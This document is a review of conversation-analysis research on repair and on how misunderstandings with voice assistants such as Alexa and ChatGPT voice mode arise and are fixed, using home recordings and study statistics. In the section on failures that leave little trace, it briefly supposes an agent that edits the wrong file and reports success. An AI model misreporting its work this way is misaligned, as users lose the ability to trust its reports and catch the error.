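# How people and AI assistants misunderstand each other: evidence from recordings of real use

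## What repair is, and how assistant use is recorded

Conversation analysis studies recorded talk in fine detail, including pauses, overlaps and emphasis, to find how people organise it. One of its main subjects is repair, which is what people do to deal with a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. Conversation analysts first described repair in talk between people. Researchers have since recorded people using voice assistants (systems such as Amazon's Alexa that people speak to and that answer aloud) and agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or calling other software). They examine these transcripts, too, for where a misunderstanding starts and whether anybody puts it right.

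*Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) includes a short case that shows the parts of a repair. Annie, the press relations officer in a Civil Defense headquarters, is collecting information for the media. She asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which ones are open. "Most of 'em," he says, and starts pointing them out. Annie interrupts to say she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads. "Oh!" says Zebrach. Eight seconds later, he starts listing the closed roads, beginning with Broadway.

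The trouble source (the word, turn or action that a repair deals with) is Annie's "ones". She used the word correctly and had no reason to think it unclear until Zebrach's answer showed how he had understood it. Her correction is a third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding revealed by the other party's reply. Her question is in first position, his answer in second and her correction in third.

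### Who starts a repair and who completes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) set out the basic scheme. It uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because people often repair talk that contains no audible mistake. One recorded speaker gets as far as "the bell r-", stops, and starts again with "the doorbell rang". People also leave real mistakes unrepaired. Another speaker says "parents of kids these age" and carries on. Mistakes therefore don't reliably predict where people will make repairs, and something may have gone wrong even where no one makes one.

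The scheme separates starting a repair from completing it, since different people may do each, and this gives four types. In the table, "speaker" means whoever produced the trouble source and "hearer" means anyone else.

| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | Someone mentions people who "were gone this year I mean this quarter" |
| Speaker | Hearer | Someone cannot think of a Mr Watts's first name, and the hearer supplies "Dan Watts" |
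| Hearer | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes it to "Well he was" |
| Hearer | Hearer | One person says the group was "playing around", and the other offers "fooling around" instead |

Annie's correction belongs in the first row, although she makes it only after Zebrach has answered.

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning that the order of turns favours it, not that people like it better. The speaker gets the first chance at a repair, usually takes it, and usually finishes before anyone else has spoken. Even when a hearer starts the repair, they mostly just point out the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it. In one recording, three children are playing water tag and Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan surely knows what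 comes after six, but she only says "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?". When Steven repeats his mistake, Nancy says only "Eleven?", and Steven then supplies the seven himself.

Listeners who have trouble with what someone said can be more or less specific about the problem. "Huh?" and "What?" don't identify which part of the last turn caused the trouble. "Who?" or "Where?" narrows it to a person or a place, and repeating part of the turn with a question word ("All the what?") narrows it to one phrase. "You mean...?" followed by a guess is the most specific, because it shows the speaker exactly what the listener has understood. People tend to try a more specific form when a weaker one has failed. In an example from *Repair* (Albert and de Ruiter, 2018), a husband says "Huh" to his wife's plan to write to a margarine company, gets an answer that doesn't help, and then repeats part of her sentence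 with a question word in place of what he missed.

Some repairs fail outright. Roger asks "Whadda you think", Ken says "Hm?", and Roger says "Forget it."

### Where in the talk a repair can come

The speaker can start a repair during the turn that contains the trouble, or in the brief moment after it when someone else could begin to speak. The hearer can start one in the next turn, and the first speaker has another chance in the turn after that. Sacks and Schegloff noted in a manuscript from about 1971 that repairs become less common with each successive turn.

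Hearers who start a repair usually do so in the turn right after the trouble source. Albert and de Ruiter cite two collections of repairs started by hearers, in which 90% of 350 and 81.5% of 185 came in that turn. Hearers also wait longer to request repair, most often about 700 milliseconds, than to give an ordinary reply, which follows after some 100 to 300. The extra wait gives the speaker another chance to fix the problem unprompted and gives the hearer time to work out what the speaker meant.

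Third-position repair depends on the fact that a reply shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. Schegloff's plainest example is "How are you?" answered by "Fine". The answer shows that the second speaker took the first turn to be finished and heard it as a question calling for a description rather than a yes or no. Choosing "Fine" over the start of a long story also shows how serious the second speaker took the enquiry to be. The second speaker did not set out to show any of this, but the answer lets the first speaker check whether they were understood without having to ask, and so does every further turn.

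When a reply shows that the first speaker has been misunderstood, that speaker can correct it at once. In a recording that Albert and de Ruiter describe, Helen has finished cooking while her daughter Claire watches television. Helen asks her to "switch that off". Claire answers with a question that shows she thinks her mother means the oven alarm. Helen says she meant the television and will see to the oven herself.

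These corrections have a recognisable build, which matters to anyone who wants to find them in a large set of transcripts. Schegloff distinguishes four components, which nearly always come in the same order:

1. An opening such as "No" or "Oh".
2. An acceptance of what the other person has just said ("that's okay"), found almost only where that person has heard a complaint and apologised or made an excuse.
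3. A rejection of the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters").
4. The repair itself, usually after "I mean".

Any of the four can be missing, so a search for "No, I meant" will find only some of the cases. The correction can also come later than the third turn. In one call to a radio programme, a teenager says that suburban children "rob" for something to do. A page and a half of transcript later, the host refers to a kid who robs a store, and the caller then explains that he meant school vandalism such as broken windows. His explanation is still in third position, because the host's remark is the first to show how the host understood "rob".

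Schegloff calls repair at this point the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides. He argues that most trouble never gets this far, because speakers and hearers catch it in the first two turns. In the remaining cases, both thought the turn was clear but understood it differently, and the hearer's reply is the first evidence of this. If the first speaker doesn't correct the reply, the conversation continues as though it had been right, and the speaker may seem to have endorsed it. After that, there is no regular place for catching the error, though it may still come out if the same matter comes up again. Ekberg (2012), in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, analysed a case where people did return to the trouble later, and described it as rare.

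In fourth-position repair, hearers correct their own misunderstanding after the speaker's next turn reveals it. Schegloff counts this as part of the same defence as third-position repair. In one example, Colonel Lehroff, a civil defence director, telephones the manager of the municipal truck yard and greets the person who answers as Phil. This is the manager's son, who has the same first name and responds to the greeting. When Lehroff asks what requests have come in for trucks, the son realises his mistake and says, "Oh you want my daddy." Schegloff found only a handful of examples and advises caution about them.

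To make a third-position repair, a speaker must understand the reply well enough to see that it rests on a misunderstanding, and which one. One radio caller with a suspended driving licence mentions that he works in a driving school. The host, evidently taking him for an instructor, asks what he does there. The caller doesn't see why the host is asking, so he can only ask "Excuse me?" and then ask again, until it emerges that he just runs errands to the motor vehicle office. The scheme describes ordinary conversation, and Schegloff warns that other settings may differ. He points to work that found no third-position repair in job interviews. We therefore need recordings to find out whether people use it with machines.

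### How often people ask for repair

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found the same system of repair in all 12 languages it sampled, which came from 8 language families. The recipient of an unclear message signals trouble, and the sender repairs it. Recipients did this about once every 1.4 minutes on average. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) quotes this rate as a sign that repair is routine and takes little effort.

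The rate counts only hearers' requests for repair. It leaves out the larger number of repairs that speakers make to their own turns before anyone reacts. The number of misunderstandings could be higher than the number of requests, because some trouble is never raised, or lower, because many requests concern only a word lost to noise.

The figure also can't be assumed to hold for assistants. Abbaschian cites a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people conversed with a conversational agent, either through a text interface or through a person who spoke the agent's words aloud. Participants started fewer repairs over text, and fewer still when they knew that a machine had produced the words. A low rate of repair with an assistant may therefore mean that the assistant understands well, or that its users don't bother to fix misunderstandings. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports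 that people writing to each other on that site start many repairs but often don't complete them.

### Recording people with assistants

Conversation analysts study audio and video of interaction that would have happened anyway. They transcribe it in a notation that records details ordinary transcripts leave out, then analyse it line by line. A dash marks a word cut off, colons mark a stretched sound, a number in parentheses gives the length of a silence to a tenth of a second, and square brackets show where two people speak at once. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 studies that apply this approach or its parent discipline, ethnomethodology, to AI, and found that miscommunication was one of their three main themes. It contrasts the approach with the questionnaires and interviews common in research on human–computer interaction, which collect what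 people say about an exchange afterwards. The difference matters a lot for studying misunderstandings, because people can't report the ones they never noticed.

A smart speaker in a kitchen is hard to record because people use it for a few seconds at a time, at no fixed hour, and few families would accept a microphone that kept everything. Martin Porcheron and colleagues at the University of Nottingham built the Conditional Voice Recorder to get round this, and the blog post *Talking with Alexa at home* (Porcheron and Reeves, 2018) describes it. The device is a credit-card-sized computer with a conference microphone on top. It monitors the room continuously but holds only the last minute of sound in memory. When its software detects "Alexa", the wake word for an Amazon Echo speaker, it saves that minute to a memory card and records for one more minute, or longer if someone uses the Echo again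 in that time. Lights show when it is listening and when it is recording, and a button turns recording off. Several households had an Echo and a recorder for about a month. The archived dataset, *Voice interfaces in everyday life* (Fischer, Reeves and Sharples, 2018), lists the collection period as December 2016 to April 2017. The transcripts are anonymised, and the audio is available only on request and for research.

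Another home recorder kept the whole interaction plus ten seconds. This protects the household's privacy better but preserves much less of the surrounding talk.

Amazon keeps its own log, which is free to researchers and covers every request that reaches the service. Because the log is text, it omits tone of voice, overlap between speakers, and whatever people said to each other. Some entries contain only the note "Text not available". Porcheron and Reeves describe a mealtime that shows how much these omissions matter. Susan, the mother, announces that she would like to play a game called Beat the Intro on the Echo. Her son Liam objects, and she says the wake word while he is still talking. Her husband Carl says a quick "yeah" between the wake word and her request. Susan then tells Liam to keep eating, and Carl backs her up. The request fails after that, and she repeats it. A text log would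 show something like two attempts at the same command. It would not show that Carl spoke while the device was waiting for an instruction, or that Susan had judged the first attempt a failure before trying again.

The recorder also misses some of what happens. It records only sound, and Porcheron and Reeves say that a video camera would have helped them work out what else was going on in the room. It would not have captured Zebrach's pointing finger. Families could switch it off or forget to switch it back on, and it could crash, so the researchers had it restart every night. The most serious gap arises because the recorder's own software had to recognise "Alexa" and, much like commercial systems, had difficulty with non-English accents. The researchers raised or lowered its sensitivity remotely, but it probably still missed most often the speakers whom an assistant is most likely to misunderstand.

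The two-minute window is well suited to studying immediate repair, because nearly all repair between people begins within a turn or two of the trouble. But it is too short to capture problems that people discover later, such as when Alexa adds the wrong item to a shopping list and the family only finds out in the shop.

### Failures that leave little trace

Three overlapping terms describe what such records are likely to miss. One concerns what the user does, another what the parties know, and the third what warning anyone gets.

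An unflagged failure is one to which the user doesn't overtly react, whether or not they noticed it. The definition refers only to behaviour, so a researcher can apply it to a transcript without guessing at anyone's thoughts. People also leave misunderstandings unmentioned when they talk to each other. In a telephone call that Schegloff analyses, Betty remarks that Ann's husband Bud can't have gone golfing. Ann takes the remark to be about herself and complains that she won't be allowed in a boat for a long time. Betty says "Awww", and a moment later asks, as if for the first time, whether Bud wasn't playing golf. She seems to have noticed the misunderstanding and chosen not to mention it.

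An unnoticed misunderstanding is one that neither party is aware of at the time, though it can still cause an open argument. During the Vietnam war, a listener rang a radio phone-in about a possible American withdrawal, and the host brought in the Korean war as a comparison. Both men then spoke of American troops "there". The caller meant Korea when he insisted that the troops were there under the United Nations, but the host was thinking of Vietnam and told him to check his facts. By the end they were nearly shouting. Each thought the other was ill-informed or bad-tempered, and neither suspected that they were talking about different countries.

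A silent failure is one that produces no usable sign of error when it happens, from either the system or the user. It can occur without a misunderstanding, as when an agent understands exactly what its user wants but edits the wrong file and reports success.

Suppose a user asks for an alarm at seven, meaning the morning, and the assistant sets it for the evening. If the assistant says only that the alarm is set, and the user goes to bed satisfied, the failure is unnoticed, unflagged and silent. If it says "seven p.m." and the user hears the error but is too tired to argue, the user has noticed the failure, but it is still unflagged and silent. If the assistant instead says that it cannot set alarms, and the user walks off without replying, the failure is unflagged but not silent, because the assistant gave a warning that someone could have used.

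Abbaschian draws a related distinction between misunderstandings that stay undetected, those that someone detects but nobody resolves, and those that people resolve. He also cites an older classification by Linell, in which the parties recognise an overt misunderstanding at once, a covert one only later and a latent one never. In both schemes, the evidence is strongest for misunderstandings that people repaired and weakest for those that nobody noticed, because outsiders see misunderstandings mainly through repair.

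Conversation analysts accept this limit deliberately. Albert and de Ruiter explain that people in conversation treat a lack of evidence of misunderstanding as enough to continue, and the analyst adopts the same standard. If two people later turn out to have understood different things, their exchange still worked for them at the time. This standard is sensible for studying how people keep a conversation going, but someone who wants to know whether an assistant did the right thing needs evidence from outside the exchange, such as a later correction, the user's next actions or the state of the finished task. In the radio case, the caller happened to get through again later in the programme and quoted page 717 of the 1968 *World Almanac*, and the host finally realised which country he meant.

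## Where misunderstandings with assistants come from

A voice assistant handles a spoken request in five steps. It detects that someone is speaking to it, decides when they have finished, turns the sound into words, chooses an action, and answers. Any step can go wrong, but the user hears only the result, and very different faults can sound the same.

In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026) counted these faults in 15 homes in the Baltimore area. The 19 participants were 66 to 94 years old, and about half had never used a voice assistant. Each household had an Amazon Echo Dot speaker for four weeks, with a small recorder that started when the Echo's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went out. The researchers matched the recordings to Amazon's logs and coded each of the resulting 2,552 pairs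 of request and response for errors. One home has no audio because its recorder malfunctioned.

The recordings are older than the publication date suggests. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024), by the same group, begins its timeline of this research in June 2023, and a preprint of the home study came out in March 2024. So the counts describe Alexa before Amazon rebuilt it around a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT.

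Errors occurred in 632 of the 2,552 exchanges (24.8%). The weekly rate stayed between 21% and 27%, so a month of practice made little difference. The table sorts the errors by step. The fourth column shows how often the user's next attempt worked, and the last shows how often the user reacted aloud, for example by saying "no", laughing or interrupting. Trying again does not count as a reaction.

| Step | What went wrong | Errors | Next attempt worked | User reacted aloud |
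|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a request | User said the wrong wake word | 49 | 31% | 8% |
| | Echo did not pick up the request | 69 | 36% | 4% |
| | Echo switched on when nobody was addressing it | 15 | 7% | 40% |
| Finding the end of the turn | User left the request unfinished | 23 | 57% | 4% |
| | Echo captured only part of the request | 29 | 28% | 21% |
| | Alexa interrupted the user | 1 | 100% | 100% |
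| Turning speech into words | Wrong transcription | 40 | 35% | 20% |
| Choosing an action | Alexa misread what the user wanted | 204 | 27% | 18% |
| | Alexa could not do what the user asked | 130 | 11% | 15% |
| Answering | No response to a correctly captured request | 57 | 18% | 0% |
| | Stock error message, cause unknown | 15 | 27% | 13% |

Some placements are approximate. For instance, the Echo may capture only part of a request because it stops listening too early or because the sound is poor.

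Over half of the errors (334) arose when Alexa already had the right words and was choosing an action. Mahmood and colleagues instead group the errors by source. The next attempt fixed 39% of the 72 errors they attributed to the user and 32% of the 154 speech recognition errors, but only 20% of the 406 that arose after Alexa had captured the request accurately. Repeating a request more clearly can help if the device misheard it, but not if the device had the right words and couldn't use them.

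### Speech that was not meant for the assistant

An Echo waits for its wake word, which keeps out most household talk, but requests can fail when users get the name wrong. Participants said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa" 49 times. The software detected something close to the wake word, logged the speech as not intended for Alexa, and did nothing. The Echo also gave no response when it missed a request altogether, and sometimes when it had captured one correctly. These three faults account for 175 errors, more than a quarter of the total. They need different remedies, but users can't tell from the silence whether to correct the name, speak up or rephrase the request.

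The Echo switched on by mistake only 15 times, but voice agents without a wake word are more prone to this problem. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) analysed video of people in Brittany using ChatGPT's "advanced voice mode" in 2025 and of museum visitors talking to a Pepper robot in 2022. Although the robot followed scripted rules and ChatGPT used a language model, both treated any speech they detected as a turn that needed a reply. In the museum, a visitor who has already said goodbye twice says "salut" ("bye") as he turns away, and the robot greets him with "bonjour" ("hello").

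People who know about this problem work around it. In one recording from Brittany, a beginner called Cédric is learning a card game from ChatGPT on his phone, with two more experienced players at the table. He asks it how many cards each player gets. Guillaume, one of the others, holds up three fingers and silently mouths "trois". ChatGPT says ten. The third player murmurs "ten cards?", and Guillaume shows three fingers again and shakes his head. When Cédric tells ChatGPT they would rather play with three, it says three is perfect to start with.

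The players had disagreed with the assistant's answer as soon as they heard it, but only in gestures and whispers, to avoid triggering the assistant. The clearest evidence that the answer was wrong for these players therefore never reached the system, and an audio log would contain little of it. Rudaz and colleagues base their argument on close analysis of three episodes, which show how this happens and how people manage it, but not how common it is.

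### A pause taken for the end of a turn

Most voice agents detect the end of a user's turn by waiting for silence. Software labels the incoming sound as speech or not speech, and the system starts its reply once silence has lasted for a set time. OpenAI does not disclose how ChatGPT's voice mode detects the end of a turn, but Rudaz and colleagues infer from the company's developer documentation that it relied on silence in 2025. They note that researchers had built systems that predict the end of a turn from intonation, grammar and meaning, but commercial products hardly used them.

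A silence threshold can't distinguish someone who has finished from someone who is searching for a word. A longer threshold reduces interruptions but slows replies. In the Baltimore homes, the experimenters had turned on an Alexa setting that gives people longer to finish, and the Echo still captured only part of 29 requests. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found both problems in 15 interviews led by a language model. The bot sometimes cut people off, and its slow replies left them unsure whether it was still active.

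The rule also fails with the small words people say to show they are listening. Emma, who has no central vision, is using a voice agent for the first time and wants ChatGPT to read her a newspaper article. When it pauses, she says "oui", "d'accord" or "voilà", as she might to encourage a person to go on. The system detects speech followed by silence and treats it as a new turn. It drops the sentence it has just begun, often in the middle of a word, and usually comments on what she said ("exactement!") before resuming the task.

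This happens five times. After the fifth, Emma twists her mouth and clicks her tongue, and she makes no more of these remarks in the several minutes remaining. The interruptions stop too, but only because she has given up an ordinary habit of conversation. Someone reading only a log of those last minutes would think the system had no problem with turn-taking.

### From words to an action

Wrong transcriptions made up only 40 of the 632 errors in the Baltimore homes, and some were evident from the assistant's answer. When one man asked Alexa about Joe Biden's family and his parents, it transcribed the name as "virus" and read out a description of the Mayaro virus.

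Far more often, Alexa got the user's words right but misinterpreted what they wanted. Reminders are a simple function, but 88 of 251 exchanges about them failed. In 69 of those, the user was trying to stop a ringing reminder. People said "Thank you" or "I got it", which would be enough for another person, but Alexa generally needed a command such as "Stop" or "Cancel". One woman told it twice that she had taken her medicine. She then tried "Cancel medicine", and Alexa asked for the date or time of the event she wanted to delete. She finally stopped the ringing by saying "Cancel the alert".

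The man who had asked about Biden's parents also asked whether Alexa had a memory of what he said to it. Alexa replied that it had found no sticky notes. He said he didn't want a sticky note but wanted Alexa to remember the conversation. His correction has the form of a third-position repair, but Alexa answered, "Okay, I've saved your sticky."

Many users assume that an assistant remembers what they have told it. In *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) studied a program for Google Home speakers that asked older adults with mild cognitive impairment whether they had taken their medication. Seven pairs, each an older adult and a family caregiver, used it for 20 weeks. One caregiver asked it whether her husband had taken his medications that morning. She assumed that a system that asked about them every day would have kept the answers, but it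 said that it didn't know how to help with that.

The researchers found breakdowns in 324 of 844 exchanges. They counted any reply that fell short of what the user expected, so their rate is not comparable with the one from Baltimore. In 68% of the breakdowns, the user expected the system to recall an earlier exchange, though a breakdown could count in more than one category. The researchers first reported on this deployment in 2022, before assistants of this kind used large language models.

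People may not notice at first that an assistant hasn't remembered a request. Another caregiver had asked for a daily medication reminder to be moved an hour later. The system made the change only for that day, so the request seemed at first to have worked.

An assistant's answer may reveal little about what went wrong. Alexa gave much the same apology, that it didn't know about that, for requests it could not carry out and for requests it could have carried out if the user had worded them differently. Someone who hears this may give up on a request that would have worked if reworded. The answering step can also fail by itself. PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, describes how Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, repeated the syllable "la" to some users for minutes. Amazon confirmed the bug and said that it affected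 few people.

### How many errors people reacted to

In the Baltimore study, Mahmood and colleagues write that about 80% of errors can be identified from users' immediate reactions or their attempts to recover. This refers to 495 of the 620 errors that disrupted an exchange (79.84%). The figure is easy to misread because most of these 495 errors drew no spoken reaction. Participants reacted aloud to only 87 of the 632 errors (13.8%), so in at least 408 cases the only sign was that the user tried to correct the request, usually by making it again.

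A "no" right after an answer suggests trouble immediately, so software could use it more easily than a repeated request. To recognize a repeat, the system has to compare the request with the one before, and the user may have changed the wording. Users neither reacted to nor corrected the other 125 disruptive errors, which makes them unflagged failures.

People also reacted aloud to some failures more often than others. They reacted to 40% of the occasions when the Echo switched on uninvited and to about a fifth of wrong transcriptions, but to none of the 57 cases in which Alexa captured a request and stayed silent. The most common reaction was "no", with 27 cases, followed by interruptions with 21 and laughter with 14. Some reactions were friendly, including six thanks and five positive comments. Software that searched only for annoyance would miss reactions like that of one man who asked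 Alexa to tell him something wonderful. When it said that it hadn't understood the question, he laughed and told it that this was okay, amazing and great.

Alexa made little use of users' reactions. It started a recovery itself after only 29 errors (4.6%), which Mahmood and colleagues take as a sign that commercial assistants neglect these reactions. The figure probably overstates how often Alexa responded to a reaction, because in 17 of the 29 cases the user had left the request unfinished and Alexa asked for the rest, which it could do without detecting any reaction. Alexa's follow-up mode, which keeps the microphone open briefly after an answer, captured some of what people said, but Alexa often labelled their remarks as audio not intended for Alexa or replied that it didn't know about that.

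By persisting, participants solved more problems than the low success rate of single attempts suggests. If a request and all its failed retries count as one problem, the 632 errors reduce to 346 problems, and participants eventually solved 160 of them (46%).

### What language models change

At the start of the third week, Mahmood and colleagues added a program powered by ChatGPT to the same speakers. Users opened it with a phrase such as "Alexa, let's chat" and could then ask follow-up questions without the wake word. Only four of the 15 households tried it, mostly around the day it was added, and they made 64 requests. Twenty of these (31%) went wrong, compared with 43% of the questions participants asked ordinary Alexa. With so few households and requests, the difference could be due to chance.

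The paper also reports a "resolution rate" of 14.1% for ChatGPT and 8.7% for Alexa, but these are shares of all requests, including those that went well. Of the errors alone, 9 of 20 were resolved for ChatGPT (45%) and 36 of 176 for Alexa (20%).

The types of error changed as well. Five of the 20 errors were misreadings of what the user wanted, and all five happened when someone was trying to leave the program. When the program asked one woman what else it could help with, she said "nothing else, thank you" and got the reply "Sorry, I don't know about that." She said "No, nothing", and ChatGPT began another answer. Only "Alexa, stop" ended the conversation. Most of the remaining errors came from capturing speech or passing it between Alexa and ChatGPT.

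The same group had earlier run a larger laboratory test of a similar program, reported in *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the summer of 2023, they recruited 20 people aged 19 to 57, who asked the assistant about symptoms of an illness, planned a free afternoon in Edinburgh, and debated whether universities should have their own police. The researchers found 367 errors in 969 exchanges, but only 110 of them disrupted the conversation. ChatGPT could often recover the meaning from context. When one person asked about the Makars Mash Bar and what it serves, the transcription read "makers Nascar what they deserve", but ChatGPT still described the restaurant.

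The benefit of a language model is clearest when the system captured only part of a request, interrupted the speaker or transcribed the words wrongly. In the laboratory, 58 of 307 such errors (19%) led ChatGPT to miss what the user wanted. In the Baltimore homes, where nearly all requests went to ordinary Alexa, at least 58 of 70 (83%) disrupted the exchange. The gap is very large, but the language model can't explain all of it, because the laboratory participants were much younger and had set tasks.

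Context helps less with names. In the Edinburgh task, which involved many street and restaurant names, a quarter of these errors became misunderstandings, compared with about one in seven in the debate. This matters at home, where many requests depend on the name of a song, a person or a medicine. When ChatGPT missed the user's meaning, it asked for clarification in only 12 of 58 cases. In the other 46, it gave an answer the user hadn't asked for. The researchers checked only whether it had identified the request, not whether its answer was correct, so some exchanges they counted as successful may have left the user with false information.

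Better language understanding did not fix faults outside the model. Nearly half of the 110 disruptions happened because the program closed or gave no response. Interruptions were most common in the debate (38 cases, compared with 22 and 24 in the other tasks), probably because people paused to work out what they thought. Emma's trouble with ChatGPT two years later had the same cause.

Models differ greatly in how often they notice that a request is unclear. *MIST* (2026) tested this with smart-home requests written for the study, not recorded in real homes. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 93.3% of the ambiguous requests, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 10.6% of the cases that called for a clarifying question. However, when the user named a device that the home didn't have, all the Gemini 2.5 models tested failed more than 70% of the time, often by trying to carry out the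 request anyway. Google has since released stronger models, which may do better.

The older problems still appear in recent field evidence. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one adult with Down syndrome who used a commercial Alexa at home for nine months. The assistant handled atypical speech poorly, depended on particular wordings and lost context between turns. The study attributes many breakdowns to the assistant's design, not to the participant's cognitive abilities. A language model should help with wording and context, and can make up for some transcription errors, but it can't interpret a request that the device never picks up.

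Press reports on Alexa+ are weaker evidence than recordings would be. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), the columnist Martin Thalberg explains why he switched the new assistant off in exasperation after a week. He had used the old Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio, and he complains that Amazon spoiled the things that had worked. One column can't establish that Alexa+ makes more errors, but the older system had less room for improvement on simple commands than on questions. In the Baltimore homes, it successfully handled 90% of timer requests and 81% of alarm requests, compared with 57% of questions.

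## How people at home notice trouble and try to fix it

When a request to an Echo without a screen fails, users have only what it says and its silences to help them work out what went wrong. *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) examines how people use this evidence, drawing on recordings from the Nottingham project. Five households each had an Echo for a month: three couples and two families with two children each. Four households put it in the kitchen or dining area and one in the living room. The recordings total over six hours and contain 883 requests. People often made several related requests in a row, and most of these runs included some kind of trouble.

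The transcripts in the paper all come from the Kents, a household of Susan, Carl and their children Liam and Emma, who are about ten. The family had been using the Echo for roughly a week. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate methods found across the five homes, so they show how people repair a failed request but not how often they use each method.

### The family quiz

The Kents have already played one music game when Emma asks her mother, Susan, for "a normal quiz". Susan tells the Echo, "Alexa, set us a family quiz." Two and a half seconds later, Alexa apologises and says it can't find the answer to the question it heard, although Susan hadn't asked one.

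Emma tries next, dropping one word to say "set a family quiz". Alexa apologises again and says it doesn't have the answer to that question. Susan quietly says "Well". Liam makes the same request with a high-pitched "please" in front, and Emma and Carl laugh while he is still speaking. This time Alexa says it couldn't understand the question it heard. Carl shortens the request to "family quiz". Susan protests that there are quizzes on there and they could have one, and Carl tries "enable family quiz". After two seconds, Alexa asks whether they want to enable Neil Family Quiz. Emma laughs, and Susan shouts "Yes!"

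Porcheron and colleagues think the Echo probably did not recognise "set" as a command for opening a game. If so, three people in a row kept the word that caused the problem and changed the words around it. They had no reason to change it, because Alexa's first two replies implied that it had understood a question but lacked the answer. Anyone who believed this would have tried a different question, but the Kents took from the replies only that the request had failed. They made bigger changes after the third reply, which did mention understanding, but by then they had also tried most of the small ones.

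Even "enable" did not get the family the game they wanted. *This Is Not What We Wanted* (Reeves, Porcheron and Fischer, 2019) returns to the same recording and reports that they wanted a game called Quiz Master, which started only some time later. In another fragment, Susan has looked up the name on her phone because nobody could remember it. So the family had the wrong name as well as the wrong verb, and none of Alexa's three error messages indicated either mistake.

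### What a reply gives people to work with

Reeves and colleagues compare the quiz with an attempt to start the music game, Beat the Intro. Emma asks for it, and Alexa replies, "you want to hear a station for b b intro, right?" The device has misheard her and is about to do something she didn't ask for, which by most measures is a worse error than failing to find a quiz. But the reply shows Emma what Alexa heard and what it is going to do, so she says no twice, and Alexa says "alright". The game hasn't started, but she has stopped the wrong action and knows that Alexa misheard the name.

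In the terms conversation analysts use for human talk, "b b intro, right?" works like "You mean...?" followed by a guess. "I can't find the answer to the question I heard" is closer to "Huh?", and it also misdescribes the turn it refers to. After a first "Huh?", a person would usually have said something more specific, but the Kents got three similar replies in a row.

A German father in another study met the same difficulty when he asked Alexa for the member countries of the WHO. *Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues, 2022) draws on Amazon's log of Alexa's transcriptions, which he did not see as he spoke. According to the log, Alexa misheard two words of his first request, and it replied that it didn't know anything about that. He then asked what the WHO was and heard about Browser Helper Objects, a kind of add-on for Internet Explorer. Suspecting that the abbreviation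 was the problem, he gave the name in full, but as "World Human Organisation". After several more attempts he got the name right and asked again for the member states. Alexa transcribed this request correctly but apparently couldn't answer it, and gave the same reply as when it had misheard him. He tried once more, got silence, and gave up after nine requests.

The answer about browser add-ons didn't give him the information he wanted, but he could tell from it that "WHO" might be the problem. Mavrina and colleagues connect this with work by Cho and Rader (2020) on Google Home, which found that the stock apology gave people the fewest clues and that an unrelated answer could give them more. Designers who replace wrong answers with apologies may therefore make errors harder to repair, even if the assistant looks more careful.

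### Silence as a sign of trouble

When Carl Kent tries to start Beat the Intro, the Echo is silent for five seconds, and Emma says, "Nope, she didn't like that." When Susan tries later, Emma makes the same remark after four and a half seconds of silence. Between people, a long pause after a request often means a refusal is coming, and Emma interprets the device's silence in much the same way.

People give the device more time than they would give each other, though. The Echo sent each request to Amazon's computers and usually took at least a second to answer, several times longer than people usually take to reply to each other. The Kents also went quiet to help it. Their laughter died down as Susan said the wake word, and nobody spoke while they waited for a response. This gave the device a clearer signal and let everyone hear any answer. Because people allow the device this extra time, they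 treat silence as a failure only after a while, and nobody knows exactly when to do so.

People learn even less from silence than from a vague apology, because they can't tell whether the device heard anything at all. When Emma makes her attempt, she pauses for just over a second after "Alexa", and Carl uses the pause to ask his family whether the game is really called Beat the Intro, since a wrong name could explain the silence. Much of the diagnosis in these recordings happens in side talk like this, which people fit into the gaps that the device's format creates.

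### Repeating, rewording and giving up

When a request fails, people usually repeat it, reword it, let someone else try, or give up. When they repeat it, they may change the emphasis or speak louder or more carefully. Susan, for example, draws out "Alexa" as "alechSA".

Mavrina and colleagues counted these methods in nine German families who had never owned a voice assistant. Each family had an Echo Dot for five weeks in early 2020. The sample included 17 adults and 11 children aged 6 to 11. A tenth family took part, but the researchers could not obtain its log. They transcribed Amazon's stored audio, grouped related requests into episodes, and visited each home three times with questionnaires. The families made an average of 519 requests each, with a range of 166 to 1,087.

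For every 100 requests, users gave up on 10.8 episodes and successfully repaired 1.95. By these averages, they repaired about 15% of the episodes that went wrong, while the older adults in Baltimore eventually solved 46% of their problems. The studies defined failure differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The tasks probably mattered too, because a child can drop a question about animals more easily than someone can ignore a ringing reminder. Also, if a family found the answer on a phone, Amazon's log would not show this, and the episode would count as abandoned.

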